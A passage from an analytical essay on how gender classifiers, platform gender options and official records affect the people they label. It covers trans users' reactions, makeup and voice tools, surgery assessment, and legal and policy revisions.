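Eleven women and eight men then used the dashboard to plan an outfit for a party, a trip and an exercise routine. After six rounds of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the full conversations, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%), but the study does not give a separate figure for guesses about gender.

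Most participants liked the dashboard. They rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.1 out of 7 on average, though five were uncomfortable that the chatbot had inferred such things. These reactions concern all four traits. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and people with less technical knowledge might trust the percentages more, or find them more disturbing.

### What transgender interviewees expected

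In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, some of whom were non-binary and three of whom worked in technology. The interviews covered possible uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, and what it would be like if the software got the person's gender right or wrong. None of the interviewees were labelled by the software during the study, so their answers are predictions.

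Seven interviewees thought misgendering by a machine would be worse than misgendering by a person. Some said it would add to what they already put up with, or that people can be corrected and software perhaps cannot. Others thought a computer's verdict would seem more objective. One man said it would feel like "a more precise mathematical analysis of me", which would make the mistake hurt more. Three interviewees expected no difference, partly because people design the software. The remaining three thought a machine would be easier to bear, and one said she would conclude that "this machine is stupid".

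Much of this disagreement is about how precise the software is. An interviewee who considers it precise has a reason to take its label seriously, while one who considers it crude can dismiss it. If that is right, reactions will change with the reputation of AI, and people may find a wrong label from a recent model harder to dismiss than they would have found one in 2018.

Two interviewees described the fourth link. They expected a machine's labels to reinforce standards of masculinity and femininity that trans people would then internalise. One of the two already reacted to strangers in a similar way. Being misgendered made him want to hide the feature responsible, and if he felt that his chest was too noticeable, he might wear longer clothes or lean forward. He was responding to how people classified him face to face, day after day, which makes his prediction about software plausible but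 doesn't confirm it.

The interviewees did not welcome any of the proposed uses, and none could think of a benefit to the people the software would label. They feared that governments or hostile individuals would use the software to watch trans people or keep them out of bathrooms. One woman thought it might become acceptable if designers could prevent such abuses, but she did not believe they could yet. Several did not object to technology that handles gender differently, such as a robot that asks for someone's name or pronouns. One suggested that technology that included trans people could be "empowering".

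### Acceptance, indifference, correction, avoidance and protest

A reaction to a label counts as a change in self-understanding only if the person comes to see themselves differently. For example, a woman whom Google has labelled male might begin to think of herself as less feminine. The table sorts reactions from these studies into five kinds and shows what changed in each case.

| Reaction | Example | What changed |
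|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A dashboard user trusted the chatbot more when its guess about her or him was right | Trust in the chatbot |
| Indifference | Some X users wrote that they did not care or that it was "not a big deal" | Nothing |
| Correction | Dashboard users overrode wrong guesses | The label and the replies |
| Avoidance | An interviewee said she might ignore a robot that assigned genders | Nothing yet, as she was imagining the robot |
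| Protest | An X user labelled male asked whether research and politics were supposed to be "male activities" | Opinion of the platform |

None of these examples shows a change in how people understand themselves. Correcting a label is a change in behaviour, which is enough for the fourth link, but people correct a label because their view of themselves has stayed the same. Avoidance would also count if someone actually did it. The most informative reaction would be for someone to accept a label they had previously considered wrong, but these studies report no clear case.

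The 2023 survey contains one possible exception. Its totals imply that 42 of the people who checked their label identified as something other than a man or a woman, and that nine of them called their label correct. They may have come to accept "male" or "female". But the survey listed "transgender" as a separate gender identity, so some of the nine could be trans men and women whom X had labelled correctly. Others may have entered their gender themselves and forgotten.

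Some dashboard users reacted in ways that did not fit neatly into any of the five kinds. One woman got better answers after telling the system that she was male. She had not come to see herself as a man, but she was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Three users noticed that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed replies when they set their gender to male. If many women chose that setting, a company that learned from these settings would record more men among its users, although nobody's gender had changed.

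Another user said that the dashboard "makes me analyze how I was speaking". This comes closest to a change in self-understanding, because the person had begun to examine their own behaviour in light of the model's guesses. Fourcade and Johns had predicted something similar when they wrote of users searching for themselves in the data. But the remark is about how the person wrote to a chatbot, not their gender, and the study did not test whether the habit lasted beyond the session.

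A man whom the chatbot had labelled female objected when it kept suggesting dresses for the party. He objected to the mistake and not to stereotyping, since he would have been happy with stereotyped advice for men. He also imagined that a less secure man, whose friends already teased him about being feminine, might find that the chatbot reinforced the teasing. As with the trans interviewees, the strongest effect anyone described was one they expected but had not observed.

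The writer whom Google labelled a man in 2012 reacted much as the mislabelled X user did. In the Nautilus article, she recalls that many women in her field found that Google had labelled them men too, and that they compared notes on Twitter. They had all searched for subjects such as web development, finance and science fiction. She concluded that Google was relying on stereotypes, and she changed her opinion of Google but not of herself. Google later stopped labelling her a man, which she attributes to shopping for dresses and looking up haircuts. She does not say that she did either to change the label.

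Some people who discussed the 2020 survey on Twitter also said that Twitter had once mislabelled their gender but now had it right, possibly because they had become more interested in gender equality. If that is the reason, the label changed because their interests did, rather than the label changing their interests. A researcher who saw only that the label and the interests had come to match could easily mistake this for an effect of the label.

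### Why the observed reactions look milder

The trans interviewees predicted distress, exclusion and even violence, while users who saw their actual labels mostly reported surprise, annoyance or curiosity. The difference does not show that the interviewees were wrong, because they were imagining security cameras and bathroom doors, where a mistake could lead to a confrontation. The users were looking at a settings page or taking part in a friendly research session, where a wrong label had few immediate consequences.

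The studies also covered different groups of people. All of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees were transgender, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their participants only as women and men. The 2023 survey included 34 mislabelled people whom the researchers classed as non-cisgender, but it does not report their feelings separately. Some respondents said the label did not bother them but might hurt a trans person. They may well have been right, but they were guessing how other people would react.

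Beretta and colleagues invited people of any gender to try a working face classifier. They do not report a direct comparison between mislabelled cisgender and transgender people, although their design could have allowed one.

These studies also did not measure long-term effects. The 2020 survey did not ask how people felt about their label, the 2023 survey asked within minutes of their looking it up, and the dashboard study ended after one session. The 2023 survey also required a working X account, so it could not have detected the strongest form of avoidance, which is closing an account because the platform keeps getting one's gender wrong.

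## People who use a gender classifier on themselves

Some people choose to have software label their gender, unlike most of the people in these surveys. For *Exploring a Makeup Support System for Transgender Passing* (2021), Chong, Maudet and colleagues interviewed 15 transgender people in Tokyo. Six had already used software to check how well they passed, meaning whether others would take them for the gender they present as. One had changed how she took photographs to get a higher score for "woman". Another called these checks a "weird game" and felt sad when the result disappointed her and validated when she passed without makeup. A trans man was curious but had never tried it, because he was afraid of being told that he did not pass.

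Participants also checked how other people classified their gender. One looked at her receipts from shops where staff record each customer's gender, though another had noticed that some cashiers press "male" for everyone. In these cases the third of the five links comes first. People look up their label, change something about themselves and check the label again.

### A makeup program that gives a score

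Chong and colleagues built a program called Flying Colors to help with this. They had followed Japanese trans communities online for three years and found that many trans women struggled to learn makeup. Some feared that shop staff would recognise them as trans, some had to hide cosmetics from their families, and tutorials for cisgender women emphasised features they wanted to conceal. Katsuki Harima, a doctor at a Tokyo gender clinic, advised on the design and participants' safety, and later became a co-author.

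The user loads a photograph, chooses to pass as a man or a woman, and tries on virtual foundation, contouring, lipstick, hair dye and so on. A neural network estimates the probability that the face is of the chosen gender, before and after the makeup. The program displays only the difference:

feedback = *p*(with makeup) − *p*(without makeup)

If a photograph scores 0.30 for "female" without makeup and 0.45 with it, the program shows the user +0.15. It can also search for the makeup colours, shapes and intensities that raise the score most, and it offers the five best combinations.

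Showing only the difference hides how the classifier rated the bare face. All participants agreed with this choice, and one pointed out that a raw score would favour cisgender women. Even so, seven were interested in seeing their own raw score.

The researchers trained the network on faces labelled "Asian" in UTKFace, a public dataset. They acknowledged that the network was severely biased, but thought this mattered little because they were using it to judge makeup, not to determine anyone's gender. Their argument is only partly convincing. An error that affects both photographs equally cancels out in the subtraction, but if the network has learned to overrate lipstick as a sign of being a woman, its advice will overrate lipstick too.

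Makeup can change the label a gender classifier gives someone. For *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014) collected pictures from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women made themselves up to look like men. A commercial program labelled 68% of the men's pictures male before the makeup and 7% afterwards. For the women, the share labelled female fell from 100% to 39%. Makeup also affected two other programs, though their error rates were already high without it. The paper calls this "gender spoofing", but the new label may be the correct one, as it may be in what strategic classification calls gaming.

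### What the Tokyo participants said

Eleven of the 15 participants were trans women or transfeminine, three were trans men, and one was transmasculine and non-binary. They recreated their usual makeup in the program, explored new styles and looked at its recommendations. On average, they rated their agreement with its feedback 4.8 out of 7 and the usefulness of its recommendations for finding new styles 5.3.

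One woman welcomed the recommendations because her score had gone down when she followed her own taste. "I will just stick to the recommendation and will not buy anything else," she said. A trans man liked that the score presented gender as a matter of degree, which let him adjust his expectations. But he thought it would discourage people from trying styles that scored badly. The non-binary participant, who presented as male at work to avoid trouble, had no personal use for the score. Another trans man found it "quite scary" for people in the middle to hear that technology could clearly sort men from women.

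Nobody reported feeling uncomfortable with the feedback. However, Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresented people who cared about passing, because they recruited through a clinic poster that promised help to look more feminine or masculine.

### The case for using gender recognition

Keyes criticised gender recognition for the harm it could do to trans people, as did Hamidi and colleagues. Chong and colleagues accept the need for consent and a way to opt out, but they object to treating trans people only as a population to protect. Many trans people in Japan do not want to disclose that they are trans, and participants in the study wanted to pass mainly to avoid discrimination, especially at work. If gender recognition software can help them pass, the researchers see no reason why only advertisers and security firms should use it.

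They also argue that software has three advantages over asking other people. It is confidential, because the program runs on the user's own computer, it is consistent from one day to the next, and the user can blame it for a low score, which they call "blameability". One participant said that after a low score "I can fault the machine instead of myself", whereas a low rating from 100 people would be disheartening.

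A score that people can easily blame on the software is less useful as a guide. Some participants thought the software was better than people at judging gender and felt obliged to trust it, even though the researchers had explained its flaws. Chong and colleagues want long-term studies of the psychological effects before anyone releases such a program, and they warn that employers could demand a certain "level of passing". They did not test whether makeup that raised the score also changed how strangers saw the person. The makeup was virtual and each participant used the program in a single visit, so the study doesn't show whether the woman who planned to follow its advice did so.

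### Snapchat's feminine and masculine filters

A gender classifier scores a face, whereas a gender filter alters the face to match the gender the user picks. In May 2019 Snapchat released two such filters, "My Twin" and "My Other Twin", which users and journalists took to be feminine and masculine. For *Swapping Gender is a Snap(chat)*, Goetz asked 28 transgender and non-binary people in the United States and Canada to photograph themselves with each filter and without one, then measured the faces. The table shows the average change from the unfiltered picture, adjusted for the size of the face in the frame.

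| Feature | Masculine filter | Feminine filter |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw width | +9% | No clear change |
| Neck width | +18% | −19% |
| Nose width | +12% | −24% |
| Eye height | −9% | +44% |
| Eyebrow thickness | +51% | −48% |
| Lip fullness | No clear change | +18% |
| Facial hair | On everyone | On nobody |
| Long hair | On nobody | On everyone |
| Makeup and smoothed skin | On nobody | On everyone |

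The filters changed the same features that participants said they used to read gender in other people's faces, yet eighteen did not want to look like either picture, and only three felt affirmed by one. Twenty-two called the filters extreme or exaggerated, and most of them meant the feminine one. Two Black participants thought the filters were made for white people, because the feminine filter gave them long, straight hair.

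Some participants learned something about themselves. One had wanted a squarer jaw and heavier eyebrows, got both from the masculine filter, and concluded, "My face is my face and I don't need to change it." Another noticed that their haircut and shirt suited the feminine picture better, and realised that strangers saw as feminine some things the participant had not thought of as gendered. A trans man was disheartened to see how far he had been from the ideal he once tried to meet, but also relieved, because he thought a closer fit would have kept him trying to live as a woman for longer.

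These remarks are closer to a change in self-understanding than the mislabelled X users' reactions were. But Goetz spoke to each person once and recruited most of them through Facebook groups for trans people. The interviews also covered how participants felt about their faces in general, so the conversation may have prompted some of these thoughts.

### Performing for a classifier

*Stepping Inside the Classification Cube* (Meshi and Forbes, 2020) describes an art installation that let people experiment with their labels. Visitors to a gallery at the University of California, Santa Cruz, stepped into a white fabric cube about three metres across. One screen showed them live on camera, with the software's estimates of their age, gender, emotion and current action, and a confidence level for each. A second screen showed animated figures labelled in the same way, and visitors could imitate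 their movements. The only gender labels were "female" and "male".

More than 2,000 people visited in two and a half weeks in spring 2019. The software kept classifying one woman as male. She tried "typical feminine gestures" without success and said she should have worn makeup to convince it. Other women also reported being repeatedly misgendered. Men found that the software's confidence score for "male" was about 60–70% without facial hair and more than 90% with it, and joked that a beard makes a man more manly. A cheerful visitor who was repeatedly labelled "angry" said the label had made her angry.

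Her case is a small example of a label that became true because it was applied, though it described a mood, which can change in seconds. The women, by contrast, changed their behaviour or thought about changing their appearance because they rejected the label. Meshi and Forbes hope that practising in such a space could lead to a "radical identity transformation" outside it. They have no evidence that it did, because they chose not to record anything or do a formal evaluation, so that visitors would feel free to play.

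### Judging the results of surgery

Surgeons have used classifiers to measure the results of facial feminisation surgery, which reshapes features such as the forehead, nose and jaw. In *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery* (2020), Chen, Lu and colleagues gave four neural networks photographs of 20 trans women. The networks labelled 53% of the frontal pictures female before surgery and 98% afterwards, the same rate as for cisgender women.

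In a later study, *Perceived Age and Gender Perception Using Facial Recognition Software*, Alper, Almeida and colleagues (2024) found a smaller improvement. They used Amazon's software on 27 trans women, and the share labelled female rose from 48.1% to 74.1%. They found no significant relationship between a better label and a patient's satisfaction with her face, but with at most 27 patients, the study was likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or stronger.

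In *Facial Feminization Surgery*, Choe, Bregman and colleagues (2023) used four neural networks and a public survey to compare procedures in 303 patients. After surgery on the area where the nose meets the forehead, the networks gendered 96% of patients correctly, compared with 68–86% for other single regions. Members of the public gave similar answers, which supports using the networks as a guide to how strangers see a face, something many patients want to change. The researchers also report that more accurate gender labels were associated with greater satisfaction, but their summary gives only average satisfaction scores, not the strength of the relationship.

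The classifier can also help plan the operation. Cedars-Sinai's *An Objective Approach to Facial Feminization Surgery* (2023) describes a program, trained on CT scans, that colours a map of the patient's face to show the surgeon which areas to set back and which to bring forward. The team intends to grade the result with the same program, so a surgeon who follows the map will tend to get a good grade whether or not anyone else sees a difference. The team also plans to ask patients how satisfied they are, which provides an independent check.

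### Training a voice

Most of the Tokyo participants thought voice mattered most for passing. Many voice-training apps measure pitch, the frequency at which the vocal folds vibrate. Povinelli, Zhu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond the "Industry Standard"*, note that apps such as Voice Tools compare users' pitch with preset feminine and masculine ranges. *TruVox*, a free program for trans women, displays feedback as the user speaks. *TruVox Web-Based Software for Vocal Pitch Training in Transgender Women* argues that although voice training puts too much emphasis on pitch, pitch is a reasonable place to start because it strongly affects how listeners judge gender and is easy to understand.

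According to *From internal echoes to sharing experiences* (2026), listeners do not consistently hear voices between about 145 and 165 Hz as ambiguous, though trainers often describe them that way. Resonance, intonation and other features also affect how listeners perceive a voice. A non-binary person who trained to reach 155 Hz could therefore meet the app's pitch target and still sound like a man or a woman to listeners.

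More sophisticated software can also be unstable. In *Speech After Gender* (2024), Netzorg, Cote and colleagues recorded three speakers who deliberately varied how masculine or feminine they sounded, and found that gender classifiers were highly sensitive to the changes. A skilled speaker can therefore change the label at will, so the label describes how someone is speaking more than who they are.

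Povinelli and colleagues interviewed six voice experts and ten trainees, whose goals included feminine, masculine and androgynous voices. The trainees tended to start with a loose idea, such as a character they wanted to sound like, and revise it as they learned more about voices and themselves, whereas a preset range gives everyone the same goal from the first day. Clear technical targets helped, but fixating on the end goal demotivated people and slowed their progress.

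### A new ability or a new standard

On one reading, these tools widen what a person can do, because someone can now deliberately, and in private, raise a score that didn't exist before. Users can also choose what to aim for. Flying Colors calculates its scores for "female" and "male" separately, so Chong and colleagues suggest that a later version could help a non-binary user lower both at once.

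On the other reading, the classifier becomes the standard for looking like a woman or a man. The woman who would buy only what the program recommended already trusted it over her own judgement. Some surgeons also give the software special authority. A 2023 review, *Facial Feminization Surgery*, calls the networks' classifications "more objective" than the opinions of patients and the public, although those classifications depend on how somebody labelled the training pictures.

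A classifier is trained to separate two groups, so its score for "female" can keep rising as a face's feminine features are exaggerated beyond those of the average woman. A program that searches for the highest score may recommend something like Snapchat's feminine filter, which most of Goetz's participants found unreal.

So far, people have often rejected the standard when it did not suit them, as Goetz's participants did. Classifiers have not become the usual standard in surgery either. Miller, Lin and colleagues reviewed more than 230 publications for *Defining Outcomes in Facial Gender-Affirming Surgery* (2025) and found that fewer than 1% of the publications reporting satisfaction used AI to assess it. The second reading becomes more plausible when somebody else acts on the score. A user can close a makeup program, but could not as easily ignore an employer who required a minimum score.

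### Whether the altered faces and voices return

These are the clearest examples so far of people changing their behaviour because of a gender label. The loop would close if their altered faces or voices entered a classifier's training data and changed which faces or voices it labelled female or male. None of these studies shows this happening. Chong and colleagues deleted their participants' photographs, and the Classification Cube kept no data.

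Researchers have collected altered faces and voices for other purposes. Chen, Dantcheva and Ross tested existing classifiers on pictures from YouTube, and Netzorg and colleagues did the same with voice recordings. The Cedars-Sinai team gave its algorithm scans from before and after surgery, apparently to check whether it could tell them apart. The team plans to add thousands more data points but does not say whether these will include the faces of patients whose surgery the algorithm guided.

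If altered faces did return to training data, their effect would depend on how developers labelled them. Suppose a trans woman uses a program like Flying Colors until a classifier labels her photograph female, then posts it online, where a developer finds it. If the developer asks her gender, the new model gains an example of a woman whom older models might have mislabelled. But in UTKFace, an earlier classifier produced the gender labels and a human annotator checked them. A developer who worked that way would record her as female because her photograph met the earlier classifier's criteria, and the new model would learn the same criteria.

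## Records of gender categories being revised

Retraining can shift a classifier's criteria without anyone deciding to change them, but adding a third option to a form or removing a label from a product requires a decision. These decisions leave records, including announcements, release notes and court judgments. The records often show who asked for a change and what the organisation altered. A looping effect also requires that the old category had changed the people who asked, and they give much less evidence of that.

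### Facebook's custom genders

On 13 February 2014 Facebook gave its American users a third choice, "custom", alongside male and female. According to Language Log's *58 Facebook genders*, which reprinted the company's statement, users could pick up to ten of 56 terms, such as "agender", "intersex" and "trans woman". They could also choose whether Facebook referred to them publicly as he, she or they. Facebook said it had compiled the list with its Network of Support, a group of LGBT advocacy organisations it had set up in 2010 with GLAAD and others.

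*New gender options for Facebook users* (Mendoza, 2014) quotes a transgender activist in San Jose who said her community had long lobbied for the change. Brielle Harrison, an engineer on the project, was transitioning and planned to switch her own entry from "Female" to "Trans Woman" on launch day. Another user, who went from "Male" to "Neutral", no longer had "to try to fit in the wrong boxes". The people who asked for the revision therefore included some whom the old options had misdescribed, which is good evidence for the fifth link.

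Part of what they objected to was recent. Brady, in *Facebook introduces choice of 50 genders*, argued that Facebook had chosen to impose the two options not long before. Bivens (2016), in *Programming violence under a progressive surface*, supports this with a history of the software. When Facebook launched in 2004, gender was an optional field on the profile page. The company later required users to choose male or female at sign-up and tried several times to clear the platform of users who had not chosen.

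The 2014 revision also reached only some parts of the system.

| Part of Facebook | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up page | Compulsory choice of male or female | The same |
| Profile page | Male or female | Male, female or custom |
| Database | Female, male or undefined | The same three values, set by the user's pronoun |
| Advertising | Male or female | Male or female, set by the user's pronoun |

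A new non-binary Facebook user had to register as male or female before reaching the custom gender options. Bivens points out that this forced the user to break Facebook's rule against giving false personal information. Meitar Moscovitz, a blogger and programmer, told Mendoza that the new options kept people from noticing that "they are categorizing you anyway".

A year later Facebook let American users type any gender they liked and extended the list of terms to nine other countries. *Facebook adds new gender option for users* (Mendoza, 2015) reports that one of the engineers responsible, Ari Chivukula, identified as transgender. Google+ had introduced a free-text field two months earlier, so competition may also have influenced the change.

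The loop would have continued if the new options then changed the people who used them. Facebook would not release figures on how many people had chosen something other than male or female. A commenter on Language Log described a friend who had wanted to enter "butch", found that it was not on the list, and settled for "transmasculine" without being sure what it meant. This is a second-hand anecdote about one person, but it fits Hacking's theory, which predicts that people will take up a description because a classification offers it. Most of the terms were in use before Facebook listed them. The year before, the Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, had surveyed 10,000 LGBT young people, and 10% described their gender as "other" or in their own words.

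Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since withdrawn some recognition of the same groups. 404 Media's *Meta deletes trans and nonbinary Messenger themes* reports that in January 2025 Meta removed two Messenger colour schemes based on the trans and non-binary pride flags. It did so around the time it announced looser rules on what users may say about LGBTQ people. Meta did not explain the removal, and the colour schemes were separate from the gender field.

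### Companies that withdrew the label from face analysis

Google's Cloud Vision service describes the contents of pictures for software developers. On 19 February 2020 it replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". Google explained in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and that the old labels conflicted with its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

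Morgan Klaus Scheuerman gave a more commercial explanation in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, suggesting that Google wanted to set itself apart from its competitors. His team had published its tests of four other companies' services a few months earlier. Google probably lost little by removing the labels, since it had never offered a separate gender classifier and Cloud Vision could already recognise more than 10,000 kinds of thing by 2017.

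In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotional state, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost these features at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft said in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Its more specific objections, such as the lack of an agreed definition, were about emotions, not gender. Microsoft kept the capabilities for some accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

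In *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*, Hill (2022) writes that activists and academics had objected to such software for years and that Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms. Some of the criticism drew on research with transgender people. But the people whose Instagram photographs Scheuerman's team tested had not asked for anything, and neither company attributed its decision to complaints from people it had mislabelled. The public record supports a simpler account, in which experts published findings and companies responded, and this is not a loop by Tsou's standard.

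Other companies still offer gender labels. In September 2026, *FaceDetail*, a reference page for Amazon's Rekognition service, listed "the predicted gender of a detected face" among the results. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells developers that the prediction is binary, depends on physical appearance and should not be used to determine anyone's gender identity. It recommends the feature for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of users who are female. Amazon has thus kept the labels "male" and "female" but disclaims the meaning most people would give them.

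Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, compared public documents about Rekognition, Google's Vision AI and the Chinese service Face++ with 19 recommended practices. They found that Rekognition and Face++ still classify gender as binary. They counted a company as following a practice if they found public evidence that it did, so their scores measure what companies disclose more than how their software behaves.

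Google withdrew gender labels from Cloud Vision, but its general-purpose model Gemini still labelled faces male or female in Elobaid's tests. Google's reason for changing Cloud Vision would apply equally to Gemini.

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose keeping gender recognition but letting people correct its output. They set aside people who reject all such labels, because no correction could satisfy them. The criteria for "female" would stay the same if a company changed only the individual result, but would gradually follow what people say about themselves if it also retrained the system on the corrections.

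### Britain's pensions computer

In the 1950s Britain's Ministry of Pensions ran one of the largest early computer systems in the world, with records on millions of taxpayers. Hundreds of transgender people tried to have the gender in their records changed between 1950 and 1970, according to the historian of computing Mar Hicks in *Digital labor trans histories*. The ministry cited the constraints of its computing systems to argue that it did not need to make these changes.

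Paper records could be easier to change. In 1958 someone used a pen to amend a line in an official register for Jonathan Ferguson, a technical writer and former wartime pilot. Time's *Coding beyond gender binary* recounts the change, drawing on Hicks's research and a contemporary newspaper report.

Hicks's *Hacking the Cis-tem* describes explicit attempts to program transgender people out of the pensions system. Transgender people knew how the state had classified them and acted on it, which covers the third link and the behavioural part of the fourth. If officials made those attempts in response to transgender people's requests, the people classified did affect the classification, but they made it more rigid. In most of Hacking's examples, experts instead loosen or rewrite a description to keep up with the people it covers.

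Computer systems still give officials a reason to refuse changes to gender markers, or discourage patients from requesting them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The computer won't do that* (2024) describes how patients of Britain's National Health Service who change their gender marker must also change their NHS number, which can separate them from vital medical records. A patient might keep a marker they consider wrong to avoid losing their medical history, and the database would not show that they had wanted to change it.

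### Court cases about a form, a register and an app

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied data protection law to gender in two rulings. In the first case, the French association Mousse, which campaigns against discrimination towards LGBT people, complained that the rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The French data protection regulator closed the complaint in 2021, and Mousse challenged that decision in court.

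The Court held in January 2025 that a railway does not need a customer's title to carry out a contract of carriage, since it can address everyone with a neutral greeting. The company had pointed to night trains with carriages reserved for one gender, but the Court found that this could not justify asking every passenger on every train for a title. In July 2025 France's highest administrative court annulled the regulator's decision to close the complaint. Mousse wanted customers to be able to buy a ticket without giving a title, rather than to have a third title added. Hacking's examples hardly cover this kind of revision, because his experts always end up with some description.

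The second case, Deldits, concerned an Iranian transgender man to whom Hungary had granted asylum in 2014. His application included medical certificates about his gender identity, but the authorities recorded him as female. They later refused to correct the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. In March 2025 the Court ruled that authorities must correct inaccurate data on gender identity even if national law provides no procedure for changing legal gender. They may ask for reasonable evidence but may not require surgery.

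The Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the record. If the register existed to identify him, "female" was inaccurate because it did not match the gender in which he lived. Correcting his entry does not change the categories, but the Court also ruled out a surgical requirement, which changes the criteria for everyone in his position across the European Union. That change is a revision in the sense of the fifth link, and it came about because someone the authorities had classified objected.

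The Australian case Tickle v Giggle involved a face classifier. Giggle for Girls, a social app for women, used face-analysis software to check new users' selfies. In 2021 the software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose birth certificate recorded her as female. The company later blocked her after a person looked at her photograph and judged her to be a man.

In August 2024 the Federal Court of Australia found that the company had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring users to look like cisgender women, and awarded her A$10,000. The judge rejected the company's argument that sex in Australian law means only sex at birth. The company appealed, Tickle cross-appealed, and a full bench heard both appeals in August 2025. The app had closed in 2022, before the trial, so the ruling did not change any classifier. Tickle's complaint was about the human reviewer, since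 the software had given her the label she wanted.

### Governments that returned to sex at birth

The United States has revised its rules on passport gender markers twice, in opposite directions. Dana Zzyym, an intersex navy veteran, sued the State Department in 2015 after it refused to issue a passport marked neither M nor F. The department issued Zzyym the first passport marked X in October 2021 and offered the marker to all applicants from April 2022. It had also stopped asking for medical evidence from people who wanted to change between M and F.

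On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, fixed at conception. The State Department stopped issuing passports with X markers and began requiring the M or F marker to match the applicant's sex at birth. Transgender and non-binary applicants sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy for most people affected. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce the policy while the case continued. The majority compared recording sex at birth to recording country of birth. The three dissenting justices stressed the harassment that transgender travellers face when their passports do not match their appearance.

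In Britain, the government commissioned Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, to review how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. Her report of March 2025 found that many had replaced questions about sex with questions about gender, or had merged the two. She recommended that public bodies ask about biological sex by default and put any question about gender identity separately. She also recommended that the NHS stop issuing new numbers with changed gender markers, and the health secretary suspended such changes for patients under 18. Her recommendations are not binding on their own. In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, in a case brought by the campaign group For Women Scotland.

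### What a record should contain

Supporters of recording sex argue that many uses of official data require information about people's bodies. Hospitals need to know whom to invite for cervical screening, and some laboratory results have different normal ranges for each sex. They also argue that small errors can distort comparisons when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose courts convict 9,900 males and 100 females of an offence in one year. If a new recording practice counts 20 of the males as women, the figure for men falls by 0.2% but the figure for women rises by 20%, which could be mistaken for a change in women's behaviour.

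One argument for recording gender identity is that it reflects how people live. Employers who discriminate usually react to the woman or man they see, not to a birth certificate they haven't seen. An identity document that contradicts its holder's appearance can also fail in its main purpose of helping officials recognise the holder. And a state that records only sex cannot find out how transgender people fare in employment or health. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that they could disappear from health data.

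Identity, however, is harder to measure. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 262,000 people said their gender identity differed from the sex registered at birth. The statistics office later withdrew its claim that the figures met the highest official standard, partly because some people with weaker English seemed to have misread the question. Asking about sex and identity separately, as Sullivan recommends, would resolve much of the dispute about statistics, but it would leave open what to print on a passport, where there is one field and strangers can read it.

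Others would often record neither. Mousse took this position on rail tickets. An essay published by the Systemic Justice Project, based at Harvard Law School, applies the same reasoning to advertising, where gender often stands in for something more specific. A company that sells bras, for example, wants to reach the people who wear them, a group that leaves out some women and includes some people who are not women. Kendra Albert, a lawyer quoted in the essay, suggests asking users which advertisements they want. Without these records, however, discrimination becomes harder to detect, as it already is among the American lenders that Dong and Wang discuss.

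### Who forced the revision

Facebook's custom options and the X passport come closest to Hacking's gay-pride example. People whom the existing options did not fit objected together, or sued, and obtained a new category. Nothing in either record suggests that the old options had made them non-binary or intersex. The old options did lead them to protest, and that change in behaviour is enough for classificatory feedback. The loop is therefore weaker than in multiple personality, where Hacking thought the diagnosis had changed how patients understood themselves.

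A revision can come from both the people classified and the law. The Hungarian authorities had to change their practice because of a European regulation, but no court would have applied it to them without the refugee's objection. It is better to ask whether the revision would have happened if the people classified had reacted differently. In Deldits and Mousse it would not have, but Google might well have dropped its labels because of published error rates alone.

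The 2025 order abolishing the X marker also meets the test, though awkwardly. The US government would have had no X marker to abolish if nobody had fought for one, so the order was partly a response to people who had changed the category. But it restored an older description and required people to fit it, much as Hicks's pension officials had tried to do, whereas Hacking's experts updated their descriptions to fit the people.

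The people classified do not always want the same revision. The founders of For Women Scotland, whom the state classifies as women, went to court because they thought officials had widened the category without involving them. Hacking's engine of reclaiming an identity describes them as well as it describes Zzyym. In his account of homosexuality, the people classified took control of the category from doctors and the police, whereas some of the people who claim the category "woman" are trying to take it back from each other.
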